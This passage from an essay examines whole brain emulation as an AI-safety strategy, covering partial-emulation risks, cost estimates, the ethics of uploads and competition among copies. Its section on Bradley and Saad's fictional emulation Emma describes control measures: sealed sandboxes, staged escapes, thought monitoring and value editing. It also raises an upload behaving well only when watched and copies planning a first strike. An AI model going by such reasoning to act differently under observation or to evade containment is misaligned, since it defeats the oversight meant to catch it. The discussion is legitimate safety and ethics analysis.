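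Another suggestion is to copy the brain's fast electrical activity but leave out the slower changes involved in learning. AI companies would then gain less, but so would everyone else. The upload might hold a sensible conversation for a minute, which chatbots can already do, but be unable to spend a week working through a new problem. It would still contain one person's memories, which might matter a great deal to her family, but it couldn't do the long, difficult work that was supposed to make AI safe.

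### Filling gaps with machine learning

Researchers who can't measure some part of a brain may be tempted to train a substitute. They could record the inputs and outputs of a group of neurons, then train an artificial network to produce the same outputs. Or they could adjust the whole emulation until it performed well on tests of memory and reasoning. Scientists already use related methods to model flies, training some models to match the animals' behaviour and others to do the same visual tasks.

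The danger is that training usually rewards good performance, and a part can perform well without working as a human brain does. Suppose an upload of Ruth, from the earlier examples, matches her almost perfectly for thirty seconds, but engineers have replaced her brain's learning rules with ones they trained for speed. The upload recognises her daughter and makes the right jokes. After a month, though, everything she has learned since the upload has come through a process no human has ever had. She might solve equations better than Ruth but gradually stop caring whether her daughter was happy, and no test in the first minute would have shown this.

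People hope uploads would be safe because they would inherit human motives. That reason weakens as an emulation relies more on trained substitutes, even though its abilities may keep improving. Engineers can easily measure whether it solves more problems, but they have no equally good way to measure whether it still cares about people as Ruth does.

The worry about machine learning applies mainly to trained parts that take over learning, motivation or judgement, which are also the parts for which researchers have the least data. Software that traces nerve fibres through a stack of images needn't affect how the finished emulation thinks. A network that predicts a synapse's strength from its size may also be fairly safe, because researchers can check its predictions against real synapses.

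### Would AI companies need the help?

Partial emulations might make little difference to AI risk, because AI companies are improving their systems quickly without copying brains, and ideas from neuroscience do not seem to have contributed much to recent AI. Critics of emulation say this is because neuroscience hasn't yet discovered much that AI developers can use. If so, neuroscience's small contribution so far can't show how dangerous later discoveries would be.

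A better answer from the critics is that if an upload could save humanity by doing something AI still couldn't, the scientists working towards it would at some point put that ability into a computer, where AI companies might get hold of it. Supporters therefore can't easily claim both that uploads would be uniquely powerful and that AI companies would learn nothing from them.

They could still claim that uploads would be valuable because they were trustworthy. If AI systems and uploads were equally capable, but nobody knew whether the AI systems were lying about their aims, an honest woman's upload might be very useful for checking the AI systems' work. This could be true even if studying her brain revealed nothing that would make AI more capable, in which case partial emulations would do little harm. But the upload would have to be affordable and faithful enough to keep her honesty.

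At least one company, Flourish, is reportedly trying to discover how the brain works. It is said to have raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists has spoken of finding the brain's "core algorithm". If Flourish succeeded, a separate emulation project would have fewer discoveries left to reveal, and racing to finish a human upload might become more attractive. If Flourish failed because its scans were too slow or too coarse, better tools from an emulation project could solve that problem.

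### An illustrative calculation

The argument doesn't require partial success to do as much harm as complete success would do good. Let *p* be the chance that a project completes a human emulation in time to help with AI, and *B* the resulting fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe, after subtracting any harm done along the way. Let *q* be the chance that the project gets only partway, and *H* the resulting rise in the risk. The expected fall in risk is then:

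p × B − q × H

Suppose a project has a 2 per cent chance of full success, which would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and a 30 per cent chance of partial success, which would raise it by 2 points. Full success would do ten times as much good as partial success would do harm, but partial success is fifteen times as likely, so on average the project raises the risk by 0.2 points (0.6 − 0.4).

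More funding could make the result worse before making it better. If it raised the chance of full success to 3 per cent and of partial success to 50 per cent, risk would rise by 1.0 − 0.6, or 0.4 points. If still more funding raised those chances to 10 and 60 per cent, risk would fall by 2.0 − 1.2, or 0.8 points. A donor who could afford only part of the work might therefore do harm by funding it, even if a government that funded all of it would do good.

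These figures are invented, and modest changes to them can reverse the conclusion. If partial success raised the risk by half a point instead of two, the original project would lower the risk by 0.25 points. The critics' case therefore depends on how much an incomplete emulation would help AI companies. Nobody has good evidence on this, but the critics can fairly argue that if a project is likely to succeed only by discovering how the brain learns, its supporters shouldn't assume the discovery would be harmless.

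### Mapping what people care about

Byrnes guesses that a group which simply set out to build brain emulations would do more harm than good, though he isn't very sure. But he strongly supports one part of the research, connectomics. In his view, the dangerous thing to discover is the cortex's learning algorithm, which he thinks is fairly uniform, and a full connectome would reveal little about it that smaller studies haven't already shown. A connectome also records a brain at a single moment, so it might help to show what an animal had learned but not the process of learning.

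Other parts of the brain contain what Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem, a few thousand small groups of neurons that produce innate drives, including the ones that make people lonely or compassionate. If researchers understood how these groups work, engineers might be able to give an AI something like human kindness. Byrnes expects this knowledge to help with alignment much more than it speeds up AI, because AI companies can build very capable systems without it.

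He says laboratories currently work out about ten of these groups a year. If there are 3,000, that would take 300 years. A connectome would not show which neurons are for compassion, but it could help scientists decide which groups to study first.

Critics answer that a whole-brain map would include the cortex as well. They add that past AI safety researchers often believed, wrongly, that their work would do more for safety than for AI companies. One critic compares a funder to someone at a used-car lot, who should go elsewhere if they can't tell the good cars from the bad, even though there may be a good one there. Byrnes thinks this is an overreaction, because funders can learn from past mistakes and still examine each proposal. He would accept a small risk of bringing AI forward in exchange for a good chance of learning something important about alignment.

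Their disagreement is partly about strategy. People who mainly want to delay advanced AI for as long as possible have reason to oppose almost anything that might speed it up, while those who think it will be built anyway have more reason to accept it arriving slightly sooner in return for better ideas about how to make it safe. Byrnes takes the second view, but he expects a basic human connectome around 2040 or 2050, so his plan would do little good if powerful AI arrived in the next few years.

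A project could avoid some of the risk by mapping only the regions responsible for drives and leaving out most of the cortex. This would lose information, because the drives influence what the cortex learns and the cortex influences the drives. It would also be useless to someone who hoped to be uploaded. But a project that aims to understand kindness well enough to build it into a machine doesn't need to copy a whole person.

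### Could uploads keep up with AI?

Some advocates hope uploading would let people keep pace with AI instead of leaving the future to it. Moravec imagined uploads who thought a thousand times faster than their biological friends. The estimates in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* are much less encouraging. Many are rough calculations the author made with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so the exact figures deserve little confidence, but the differences they show are very large.

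A single upload would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips. At 20,000 per upload, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 uploads. Each would cost about $40,000 an hour to run. Even if an upload worked at five times human speed, the work a human does in an hour would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

The chips also limit how fast an upload could think. The program has to update every neuron once per 100 microseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one update before starting the next. They have 100 microseconds for each update at human speed, 20 at five times human speed, 10 at ten times, and 0.1 at Moravec's speed. Calculating what the neurons do takes about 11 microseconds, even before the chips exchange any signals, so this design can't reach ten times human speed.

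Better chips and simpler models could change these limits. Engineers might also train a smaller program to imitate the upload, which could work for the next few seconds of its behaviour, according to the memo. It is much less certain that the program would still think like the same person months later, and using it would be another way of replacing human parts with trained ones. Better chips would also benefit AI systems, which, unlike uploads, wouldn't have to keep working like a human brain.

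The memo therefore concludes that the safety case for emulation is weak. Uploads would probably arrive too late and cost too much to supervise AI, and people could ask living humans about their values without scanning anyone. It also casts doubt on whether an upload would be more trustworthy than a well-tested AI, partly because a small error in the copy might make it act drunk. This doubt is harder to assess because, although engineers can inspect an AI system more easily than a brain, inspection hasn't yet made anyone confident that a very capable AI would be safe.

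The most hopeful case for emulation is a worldwide moratorium on more advanced AI, which might give scientists time to finish an upload. The memo's author gives this a rough value. An investment of $100 million might make emulation available about nine days sooner, and there is perhaps a 0.3 per cent chance that those days would matter because the moratorium was about to collapse. The author puts the chance of a moratorium in which uploads were useful at 1 per cent, and assumes that having them in time would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying the three gives:

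0.003 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.000003

One author estimates that spending $100 million on brain emulation research would reduce AI risk by three in a million, and thinks this is probably not a good use of the money. The author also estimates that the same investment would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, which seems to answer critics who call the research harmful.

But the two estimates together give the critics some support. If each extra year of preparation for AI lowered the risk by one percentage point, losing a day would raise it by about 27 in a million, nine times the benefit. The investment would do more good than harm only if an extra year lowered the risk by less than about a tenth of a percentage point. The author calls the one-day estimate generous, so the true harm may be smaller. Even so, if these figures are right and time to prepare is valuable, the investment would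 be slightly harmful as well as poor value.

A moratorium would also make leaks from emulation research more serious. While AI companies are free to experiment, they may soon discover on their own whatever they could learn from a partial emulation. If governments stopped those experiments, brain research could become one of the main sources of new ideas for AI, and every useful discovery would make the moratorium harder to enforce. Governments that wanted uploads to come first would therefore also have to restrict AI based on brain research, while allowing enough of that research to complete an upload.

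## Whether an uploaded person would be safe, and how they could be treated

Suppose scientists upload Ruth accurately. Some people who worry about AI would trust her much more than an equally capable AI system, because nobody would have to teach her what cruelty is or why it is bad. Even some opponents of emulation research, who fear what AI companies would do with partial emulations, regard a complete human emulation as mostly aligned already.

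Their confidence depends on the copy being accurate, on the original being a decent person, and on her values lasting in conditions no human has lived in. Developers would be tempted to choose the original for ability rather than decency, and ordinary decency may not be enough. Ruth cares more about her daughter than about strangers, so an upload that kept her values wouldn't necessarily want what everyone else wants. Her preference does little harm while she has an ordinary amount of power, because other people can sue her, vote against her or refuse to work with her.

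In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a future in which the public is reassured by humanity's record of raising human brains to share human values, mostly without catastrophe. But that record comes from people who thought about as fast as their neighbours, needed sleep and couldn't copy themselves, which may not be true of uploads.

### What new powers could do to her values

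At a thousand times human speed, Ruth would live through about 83 years in one calendar month. If she was forty when the clinic scanned her, she would finish the month with 123 years of experience, more than any human has ever had. If her supervisors slept for eight hours, she would spend about 11 months unsupervised. People's values often change over a lifetime, but usually slowly enough for their families to notice and object.

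Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware, partly because chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. But by the rough estimates in the 2026 memo on brain emulation and AI, an upload on current hardware couldn't run even ten times faster than a person. At five times human speed, Ruth would live through only five months in each calendar month, and her supervisors might be able to keep up.

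Speed would also isolate Ruth from her daughter and everyone else who still thought at human speed. The company of other fast uploads might keep her sane, but her values could still change. People behave well partly because others react when they don't, and a small group of uploads could spend decades with only each other to react to what they did.

If Ruth could edit her own mind, her values could change much faster. Suppose guilt stops her from concentrating on an urgent project, so she turns the guilt down for a week. When the week ends, she has to decide whether to turn it back up while she feels less of it, and she may well prefer to stay that way. This could happen without her ever having a bad motive. Her developers could forbid all self-editing, but then she couldn't treat her own depression either.

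If Ruth were copied, she could act in large numbers. Human plotters have to recruit accomplices, who may want different things or go to the police, but a thousand copies of Ruth would start with the same aims and secrets. They still might not always cooperate, perhaps because they disagreed over which of them could spend time with her daughter.

Copies of an uploaded person would also be poor at checking one another's work. If each reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw one time in ten, five who judge independently will all miss it only once in 100,000, but five fresh copies of one reviewer might all miss it one time in ten.

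### Whether a kind person could cause a catastrophe by mistake

AI-safety writers have argued about whether even a kind human would be safe after becoming superintelligent. One agreed that an upload would probably be safer than an AI system produced by machine learning, but doubted that it would be safe enough. Even the nicest and cleverest people make mistakes, and an uploaded person would have to avoid a fatal one for what might feel like millions of years. She might misjudge a physics experiment, or sincerely conclude that everyone would be better off in a hive mind.

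Another writer replied that such a person would also be far better at assessing risks and reflecting on morality. The writer added that if even she would probably destroy the world, there is little hope of aligning any superintelligence, and a temporary pause in AI development would only delay the disaster. The more pessimistic writer agreed that a temporary pause would only delay the disaster, and wanted a pause that lasted at least until the whole world agreed to go ahead and accepted the remaining risk.

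Much depends on how quickly greater ability would make mistakes rarer. If Ruth had a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake in each subjective year, the chance of at least one in a million years would be about 63 per cent. If greater ability cut the yearly chance to one in a billion, the chance over the same period would be about 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and greater power would also give her more ways to do harm.

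The optimistic reply works better for the physics experiment than for the hive mind. More intelligence would help Ruth predict what an experiment would do, but it wouldn't necessarily stop her from imposing a decision that other people rejected. The writer of the reply suggested uploading and enhancing several people, so that no one set of values would dominate. This would help only if these people were different enough to disagree and strong enough to restrain one another.

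### One owner, many copies

The owner of the first upload might be more dangerous than the upload. A dictator today depends on thousands of soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom may refuse an order. If he could scan one obedient officer and run 100,000 copies, he would depend much less on people who might refuse. Bradley and Saad end their story with the developer preparing special editions of its emulation for armies and totalitarian regimes.

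If the world's AI chips can run only about 2,000 uploads, an army of them is a distant prospect. But 2,000 copies of one gifted weapons designer might give a state a decisive lead, and its rivals might attack before it could use that lead.

Publishing the technology would make it harder for one group to stay ahead. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour open research and open-source software, because they think openness would make brain emulation safer if people can keep the computers secure. They think openness may be more dangerous if computers turn out to be deeply and unavoidably insecure. Computer security would also matter for Ruth's own safety, because a thief who copied her file would have kidnapped her.

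### What people could do to her

The thief could run copies of Ruth anywhere, and the police might rescue one without knowing how many others existed. A legal owner could do nearly as much. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) examines how such dangers should affect policy for developing the technology. In its report on Sandberg's work, Gizmodo warns that without suitable laws, people might treat a human emulation as a non-person and edit it destructively. Someone who enjoyed hurting Ruth could torture her, erase her memory of it and start again, and she would be unable to report it.

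Sandberg also asks whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. To save money, Ruth's owner could run her at a thousandth of human speed. Her daughter would grow from ten to twenty in what felt to Ruth like less than four days. Ruth would miss her daughter's adolescence, even though her owner hadn't hurt or deleted her.

Switching her off is harder to judge. If her owner pauses her and later restarts her, she may lose no more than a patient does under anaesthetic, apart from missed time with other people. If he deletes the only copy, she is dead. BioEdge asks whether the emulated being has really died if identical copies remain. On Parfit's view, the answer depends on how long the deleted copy had lived apart from the others, just as it mattered how long the clinic waited before killing the original Ruth.

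Honouring a right to keep running would cost about $350 million a year for each upload, at the memo's estimate of $40,000 an hour. A government might instead guarantee to store an uploaded person's file until running it became cheaper, but that person would then depend on later governments to restart them.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that protecting emulations depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics, and that many competing institutions would protect them better than one central monopoly. Competition would help an uploaded person who could move to another host if their own treated them badly. But they would also need to know that the old host hadn't kept a copy of them, which probably requires an inspector with authority over all the hosts.

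### Animals and early failures

Some of the worst treatment might be accidental, and could begin before anyone uploads a human. Sandberg's proposed principle of analogy, as BioEdge explains it, is that researchers should assume an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. A laboratory that needed permission to hurt a mouse would also need it to hurt an emulated mouse.

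Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg's argument that someone who pinches an emulated mouse's tail acts on the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a real mouse's. The argument would count against the pinch even if the emulated mouse felt nothing, but it hardly applies to a scientist who is trying to cure a disease and takes no pleasure in the animal's pain. Sandberg therefore still needs the principle of analogy for most research.

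The principle could harm real animals. Some people hope that laboratories will replace them with virtual animals, but a laboratory that faced the same rules for both would have less reason to switch. If emulated mice don't suffer, switching would spare real mice a great deal of pain. If emulated mice do suffer, switching would only transfer the pain to them, and researchers could easily make more copies of them.

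Researchers also can't rely on size to judge which simulations matter morally. Sandberg has worried about CyberChild, a program with only 21 neurons in each brain region, because its many connected regions made it more like a whole organism than Spaun, a problem-solving model with 2.5 million neurons. He doesn't claim that CyberChild felt anything, but he wants researchers to stay uncertain, partly because deciding that a simulation can't matter is so convenient for them.

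The first human emulations would probably be less accurate than Ruth's. A flawed scan could produce someone with brain damage, and Gizmodo quotes Sandberg's warning that an emulation could have rights but an existence "not worth experiencing", or be unable to say what it wanted. Inverse reported that he also told an audience, "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses." Developers could pause a damaged emulation and hope to repair it later, which doctors can't do with their patients. But a company could also use the pause to avoid difficult decisions, and end up with thousands of stored people whom nobody had the money or the will to repair.

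### Votes and money when citizens can copy themselves

The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* expected that within ten years of the first digital minds, about half of citizens would support protecting them from basic harms and about a third would support further civil rights. Full citizenship would protect Ruth much better than a law against cruelty, but it would create problems for everyone else.

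Suppose Ruth's town has 10,000 voters. If each upload has a vote, a rich candidate could win by creating 10,001 copies of herself on election day. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who makes copies might have to share her vote with them. If she made ten copies, each of the eleven would have an eleventh of a vote. This would prevent the fraud, but after thirty years apart they would be eleven people with different jobs and opinions, and all of them could reasonably complain about having only a fraction of a vote. Copies could instead earn a full vote after several years, but a patient candidate could create them that far ahead of the election.

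Welfare payments raise a similar problem. If a government divides $10 billion a year equally among a million people, each gets $10,000. If 99 million uploads join them, each gets $100. That might be enough for an upload once computing is very cheap, but it would not keep a human alive. The government could instead spend the money wherever it bought the most life, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that this could mean paying for a year of a digital mind's life instead of a day of a human's.

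Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider limits on copying. If people could make a baby every few minutes by feeding garden waste into a machine, governments would surely restrict its use, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside enough money for each child's needs. A rule that would be fair to humans in that situation could also be fair to uploads. This lets them support limits on copying while keeping the principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of.

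Shulman and Bostrom worry more about "super-beneficiaries", beings who get far more well-being from the same resources than any human could. A utilitarian might have to give them everything. Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent. If digital minds made the world a million times richer, humans would still have a hundred times what they have now, and the super-beneficiaries would lose almost nothing.

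*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse two kinds of claim. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual who is unusually good at turning resources into well-being, but one of their reasons for expecting such beings is that digital minds will be numerous. A faithful copy of Ruth who lived at human speed would have roughly an ordinary woman's needs. A billion such copies could together outweigh humanity even if none had a stronger claim than her neighbour, so limits on copying could achieve much of what the 99.99 per cent compromise is meant to achieve.

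Humans would also need some assurance that the uploads would keep the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom suggest ensuring that a large majority of the digital minds created want to uphold it. Designers might build that wish into a new AI system, but with uploads they would have to choose people who already had it or edit those who didn't. Inherited kindness might not be enough, since kind uploads could decide that the energy keeping one human alive would do more good running many people like themselves.

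### When safety measures would be wrongs

Developers could make an upload less dangerous by locking her up, watching her thoughts and changing her values, but doing any of these to a person would usually be a serious wrong. Bradley and Saad examine this conflict through a fictional emulation called Emma.

In their story, AI causes several catastrophes in the 2030s and governments ban the most advanced systems. By 2080 a company called OpenMind has turned to brain emulation instead. It builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not an upload of any one person. Making her mind coherent takes the equivalent of several million years of brain activity. OpenMind then tests whether she is safe. For example, it lets her believe she has escaped and watches whether she copies herself or tries to exterminate her enemies. If she chooses badly, OpenMind erases her memory, adjusts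 her brain and tests her again.

| What OpenMind does | Why it helps with safety | What it would be if done to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her in a sealed virtual world | She can't reach outside computers | Imprisonment |
| Fakes her escape | Shows what she would do if free | Deception |
| Monitors her thoughts | Reveals a plan before she acts on it | Surveillance |
| Removes unwanted beliefs and goals | Keeps her from turning against humanity | Brainwashing |
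| Limits her abilities | Makes her easier to control | Stunting her development |
| Deletes unsatisfactory versions | Gets rid of dangerous minds | Killing |

Bradley and Saad add that OpenMind wrongs Emma by creating her for its own purposes, making her suffer, exploiting her labour and giving her no political voice. To justify the project, OpenMind would have to avoid or excuse all ten wrongs and show that it hadn't overlooked others. A mind with such an unusual history might suffer in ways no human can imagine.

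The problem remains even if Emma may not be conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to give less than a 1 per cent chance that she has interests like a human's. One stage of her testing lasts about ten million subjective years, so even a 1 per cent chance means an expected 100,000 years of testing on someone with such interests.

Emma's confinement is the hardest wrong to avoid. OpenMind eventually tells her where she is. She says she would prefer to leave, but its security system stops her whenever she tries to escape. Bradley and Saad argue that imprisoning an innocent human would be wrong, so imprisoning Emma is wrong too. OpenMind could give her a larger, more pleasant virtual world, but Bradley and Saad think innocent prisoners are wronged no matter how much freedom they have inside the prison.

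OpenMind could reply that quarantine is a better comparison than prison. Governments sometimes isolate innocent people who carry a dangerous infection, and most people accept this if it is brief and necessary. Bradley and Saad don't discuss quarantine, but their answer to a similar defence of deleting Emma applies here. OpenMind created her knowing that she would be dangerous, so it can't excuse what it does to her as self-defence. Similarly, a doctor who deliberately infects a healthy patient may then have to isolate her, but he has still wronged her.

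Another possible defence is that a less ethical company would otherwise reach the market first and treat its emulations worse. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way, they create the race that each claims to fear. They admit that the ethics of such races is difficult, but hold that the leading company has a special duty not to make the race worse. OpenMind also could not make up for the harm by giving Emma a great deal of pleasure afterwards, because this would benefit only the latest version of her and not the earlier versions the company deleted.

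OpenMind can't get Emma's consent to the process that creates her, but Ruth could agree before her scan to spend a month in isolation and to let researchers stage some of what she sees. This would make the testing much more like an ordinary medical trial. The researchers should run her at human speed, because at a thousand times that speed the month would feel like 83 years in prison. They could slow her down while a committee decided whether to release her, but not during the tests, which are useful only if she has time to think and act.

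Even so, volunteers in medical trials can normally withdraw. If Ruth's upload changed her mind after three days, researchers would have to either let her out and lose their protection against a dangerous upload, or hold her against her will. If the upload is a different person from Ruth, the upload never consented. Ruth's consent would also make the tests less informative, because her upload would know that some events were staged and might behave well in case she was being watched.

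If people could trust alignment by inheritance, they would have little reason to confine Ruth. The conflict arises because the first upload would have powers no human has had, and her developers would have no record of how people use them. They could reduce the need for confinement by giving her those powers gradually. An upload who ran at human speed and could neither copy nor edit herself would be little more dangerous than the original Ruth. Bradley and Saad would still call some of these limits stunting, but ordinary people don't have these powers either, so it is less clear that withholding them for a few years would wrong the upload.

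Bradley and Saad want developers to delay creating such minds until they have solved the problem of ethical alignment, though the two don't claim that solving it is impossible. They also suggest legal protections and a tax on mistreatment that would be higher for systems with more signs of having interests.

### Who could upload, and who could refuse

A person's consent to being scanned would not settle what may happen to her copies. In Emma's story, OpenMind lets her divide a problem among copies who exist just long enough to solve their parts and report back. Suppose Ruth's upload agreed to this arrangement and then made a copy. Both would remember agreeing, but one would have an hour to live, and she might not feel as calm about it as she had expected. A fair contract would have to let her refuse at that point, which would make short-lived copies much less attractive to an employer.

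Torres, who expects only a rich elite to merge with AI, asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on. Following the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, Torres says the very rich see uploading as an escape from a world they are destroying. Only the very rich could pay $350 million a year for their own early uploads, but companies might pay to upload people with valuable skills and then own the uploads. Poor people might therefore be able to upload, as workers who could never leave their employer's machines.

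Even an upload who belonged to nobody would stop thinking if she couldn't pay for computing. Owning her own hardware would help, but she would still need electricity and somebody outside the computer to make repairs. Live Science reports that Sandberg compares destructive scanning to assisted suicide. A clinic that offered it would have to tell clients how likely they were to survive and who would control them afterwards.

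People could realistically refuse to upload only if they could live without competing against uploads for work. If uploads came to dominate the economy, people who owned farms or shares in the uploads' companies might live very well, but those with only their labour to sell might have to upload or depend on whatever the uploads gave them. Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01 per cent could be ample for both groups, but only if the law divided it among all humans instead of leaving it to those who already owned property. Humans would have the best chance of getting such a law while most voters were still human.

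## What competition among copies would select for

Uploads who copied themselves would bring back natural selection in a faster form, though an upload who never did so would drop out of it, like anyone who has no children. Anyone who recommends uploading as the next stage of evolution should therefore ask what evolution would do afterwards. Several writers have tried to work this out, and most of their answers are discouraging, even though two of the writers are enthusiasts.

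### Selection without genes

Natural selection can act on things without DNA if they meet three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023) relies on these conditions in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Uploads would meet all three. They would start as scans of different people and then diverge through experience or editing. A new copy would be almost exactly like its original, and an upload who earned more could pay for more copies.

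A human generation takes about 25 years, and children are born with none of what their parents have learned. Copying an upload might take only as long as writing a large file to new hardware, and the copy would have everything the original had learned by then. If an upload trained itself to work through every weekend, all later copies of it would start with that habit.

Small advantages would therefore add up quickly. If one type of upload leaves 1 per cent more copies than the others in each round of copying, its odds after *n* rounds are:

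odds after n rounds = starting odds × 1.01ⁿ

Over 1,000 rounds, the odds grow about 21,000-fold, so a type that starts as one upload in 10,000 ends up as about two thirds of the population. Humans take 25,000 years to go through 1,000 generations, but uploads who copied themselves once a week would get through 1,000 rounds in 19 years.

The calculation assumes that the advantage never shrinks, which is often false, because a rare skill pays less once a million copies have it. Still, a type can spread just by being better at paying for copies, even if it is no wiser or happier than the others.

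### Wages that fall to the price of a computer

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagines that someone offers to finance a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, even if it had to repay the cost of its own computer.

Suppose a contract lawyer earns $100 an hour and the hardware to run an uploaded one costs $10 an hour. Most uploaded lawyers would refuse to make copies who had to live on less than $50 an hour, but a few would accept $12. Those few keep copying themselves until the wage falls to $12, unless they agree on a limit. By then most contract lawyers are copies of a handful of people, and the lawyers who held out for $50 have to find other work or live on their savings.

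Hanson later gave Gizmodo a rule for where wages would settle:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + the extra needed to attract a second competitor

If training a lawyer costs $1 million, and 1,000 copies each work 2,000 hours, training adds 50 cents an hour. Adding $10 an hour for hardware and an extra $1.50 brings the wage to $12 an hour. A human lawyer who has to buy food and pay rent could not live on that for long.

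These numbers apply to a distant future. An upload would now cost about $40,000 an hour to run, according to the 2026 memo on brain emulation, and that price would have to halve twelve times to reach $10. At the rate Kurzweil reports for computing, this would take 16 years, and until then humans would be much cheaper. Hanson also assumes that nobody has built AI as capable as people by the time uploads arrive, and he says the upload era would end once somebody did so at a competitive price.

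Hanson expects competition to change what uploads want while that era lasts. Lenders would look for capable people with extreme and pliable values, because their copies would be the most likely to repay. Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would own a shrinking share of the wealth, and in the long run so would those who copied themselves recklessly just because they liked company. The winners would spend money only on what raised their long-term earnings, and they would seldom have children, since a copied adult can start work at once. A copy who tried something risky and ran out of money would lose its computer, so Hanson also expects selection to favour people who regard this kind of death as little worse than forgetting a drunken party.

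Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes the result of competition among emulated people, whom he calls "ems." In his scenario, most ems work most of the time, and most are temporary copies deleted after a short task. Ordinary humans live comfortably on the margins of em society.

Hanson doesn't think this would be a tragedy. The uploads who made the most copies would be people who valued life even when it was hard or short. By copying themselves, they would show they preferred many poorer copies to one richer one, much as parents give up money and leisure to have children. He has a point, because most people in history were very poor by modern standards, and few of us would say their lives were not worth living.

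But selection would favour uploads who accepted such a life, whether or not it was good for them. A lender cares whether Ruth's copy will repay the loan, so a wretched copy who never missed a payment would be as good an investment as a cheerful one. Econlib (2016) points out in a critique of the book that Hanson often predicts how ems would live from how people live now, although he expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. It asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. This objection is hard to dismiss because Hanson himself, in a 1994 article, expected the most extreme values to win.

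### Copies that die for the group

When wages barely cover the cost of a computer, a small gain in productivity can determine who stays in business. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that uploads who didn't mind being deleted would have the largest gains.

An employer could save Ruth's state on a morning when she was rested and thinking clearly. For each short job, a computer would start a copy from that state, let it finish, and then delete it to make room for the next. If the ordinary Ruth sleeps for a third of the day and averages 60 per cent of her best output while awake, she averages 40 per cent over 24 hours. The fresh copies would do two and a half times as much work on the same hardware. Work that costs her $10 to produce would cost them $4, and she would go out of business at any price in between.

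Shulman calls a group whose members accept this a superorganism. Some would accept it because they shared Parfit's view of survival, and others out of loyalty. He suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her projects. Biology suggests why selection might favour this attitude. By a rule named after William Hamilton, natural selection favours helping a relative at one's own expense when:

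relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to oneself

Human siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a sacrifice for a sibling is worth making only if it helps the sibling more than twice as much as it harms the one making it. Relatedness between two fresh copies is effectively one, so a sacrifice would be worth making whenever the help to the other copy exceeds the harm.

Superorganisms could also improve themselves by trying different training methods, or the software equivalent of brain surgery, on thousands of copies, then keeping the best and deleting the rest, a practice that would horrify anyone else. They would also be dangerous enemies. Shulman describes a war in which whoever strikes first destroys the other side but loses 90 per cent of its own population in the retaliation. That prospect would appall ordinary people, but a superorganism might attack anyway because it could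 replace its losses as soon as it had built enough computers.

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that contracts and property rights could achieve most of these gains without such devotion. Before being copied, a mind could agree that its copies would stop running when they could no longer pay. He adds that workers constantly reset to one saved state would be slow to innovate, because there may be no known way to merge what different copies have learned. Evolution has also long shaped humans for teamwork, so he thinks pushing them further towards total loyalty would probably weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

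This is a good argument against expecting a single superorganism to take over the world. It is less reassuring about individual copies, because Hanson's contracts would also end their lives on schedule. He says the contracts would select for people who accept such terms peacefully, though less strongly than Shulman expects.

### What might be too expensive to keep

Hanson and Shulman describe workers who are still recognisably human. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers whether competition might eventually remove what people value most about being human.

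One of his two scenarios concerns activities such as play, music and humour. People may enjoy them partly because they once helped our ancestors to attract mates and allies, since it is hard to fake being funny or dancing well. An upload could prove her abilities more easily by letting an employer test her or inspect her software. Her jokes would then use up computing time without earning anything, and a rival who never joked could undercut her. An upload who turned down profitable work for love might also lose out to rivals.

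In Bostrom's other scenario, uploads outsource parts of their minds the way companies outsource payroll. An upload might buy a specialised program for arithmetic, then one for writing, and eventually one for planning, becoming more competitive with each purchase. The result may be a very capable collection of programs with no conscious mind among them, which is one way to reach what Bostrom calls a "Disneyland with no children".

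Bostrom offers these as possibilities, not forecasts. He argues that if competition favoured such minds, the only remedy might be a worldwide policy that changed which minds prospered. It could, for example, control reproduction, or tax minds without the valued traits and subsidise those that kept them. One country could not do this alone, because its citizens would be competing with people elsewhere who had given up those traits.

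Moravec (1992) reached a similar conclusion much earlier and welcomed it. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he imagines uploads and AIs trading their work for memory and computing time. He admits that a human "would likely fare poorly" there, like someone in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To stay sane, the upload needs a simulated body and surroundings, and all data has to reach her as familiar objects, such as books or piles of coins. Moravec estimates that a human mind would fit in less than 10¹⁵ bits but would take about 10¹⁸ with a body and surroundings. If an AI of equal ability needed only the smaller amount, the memory that held one such upload could hold a thousand AIs.

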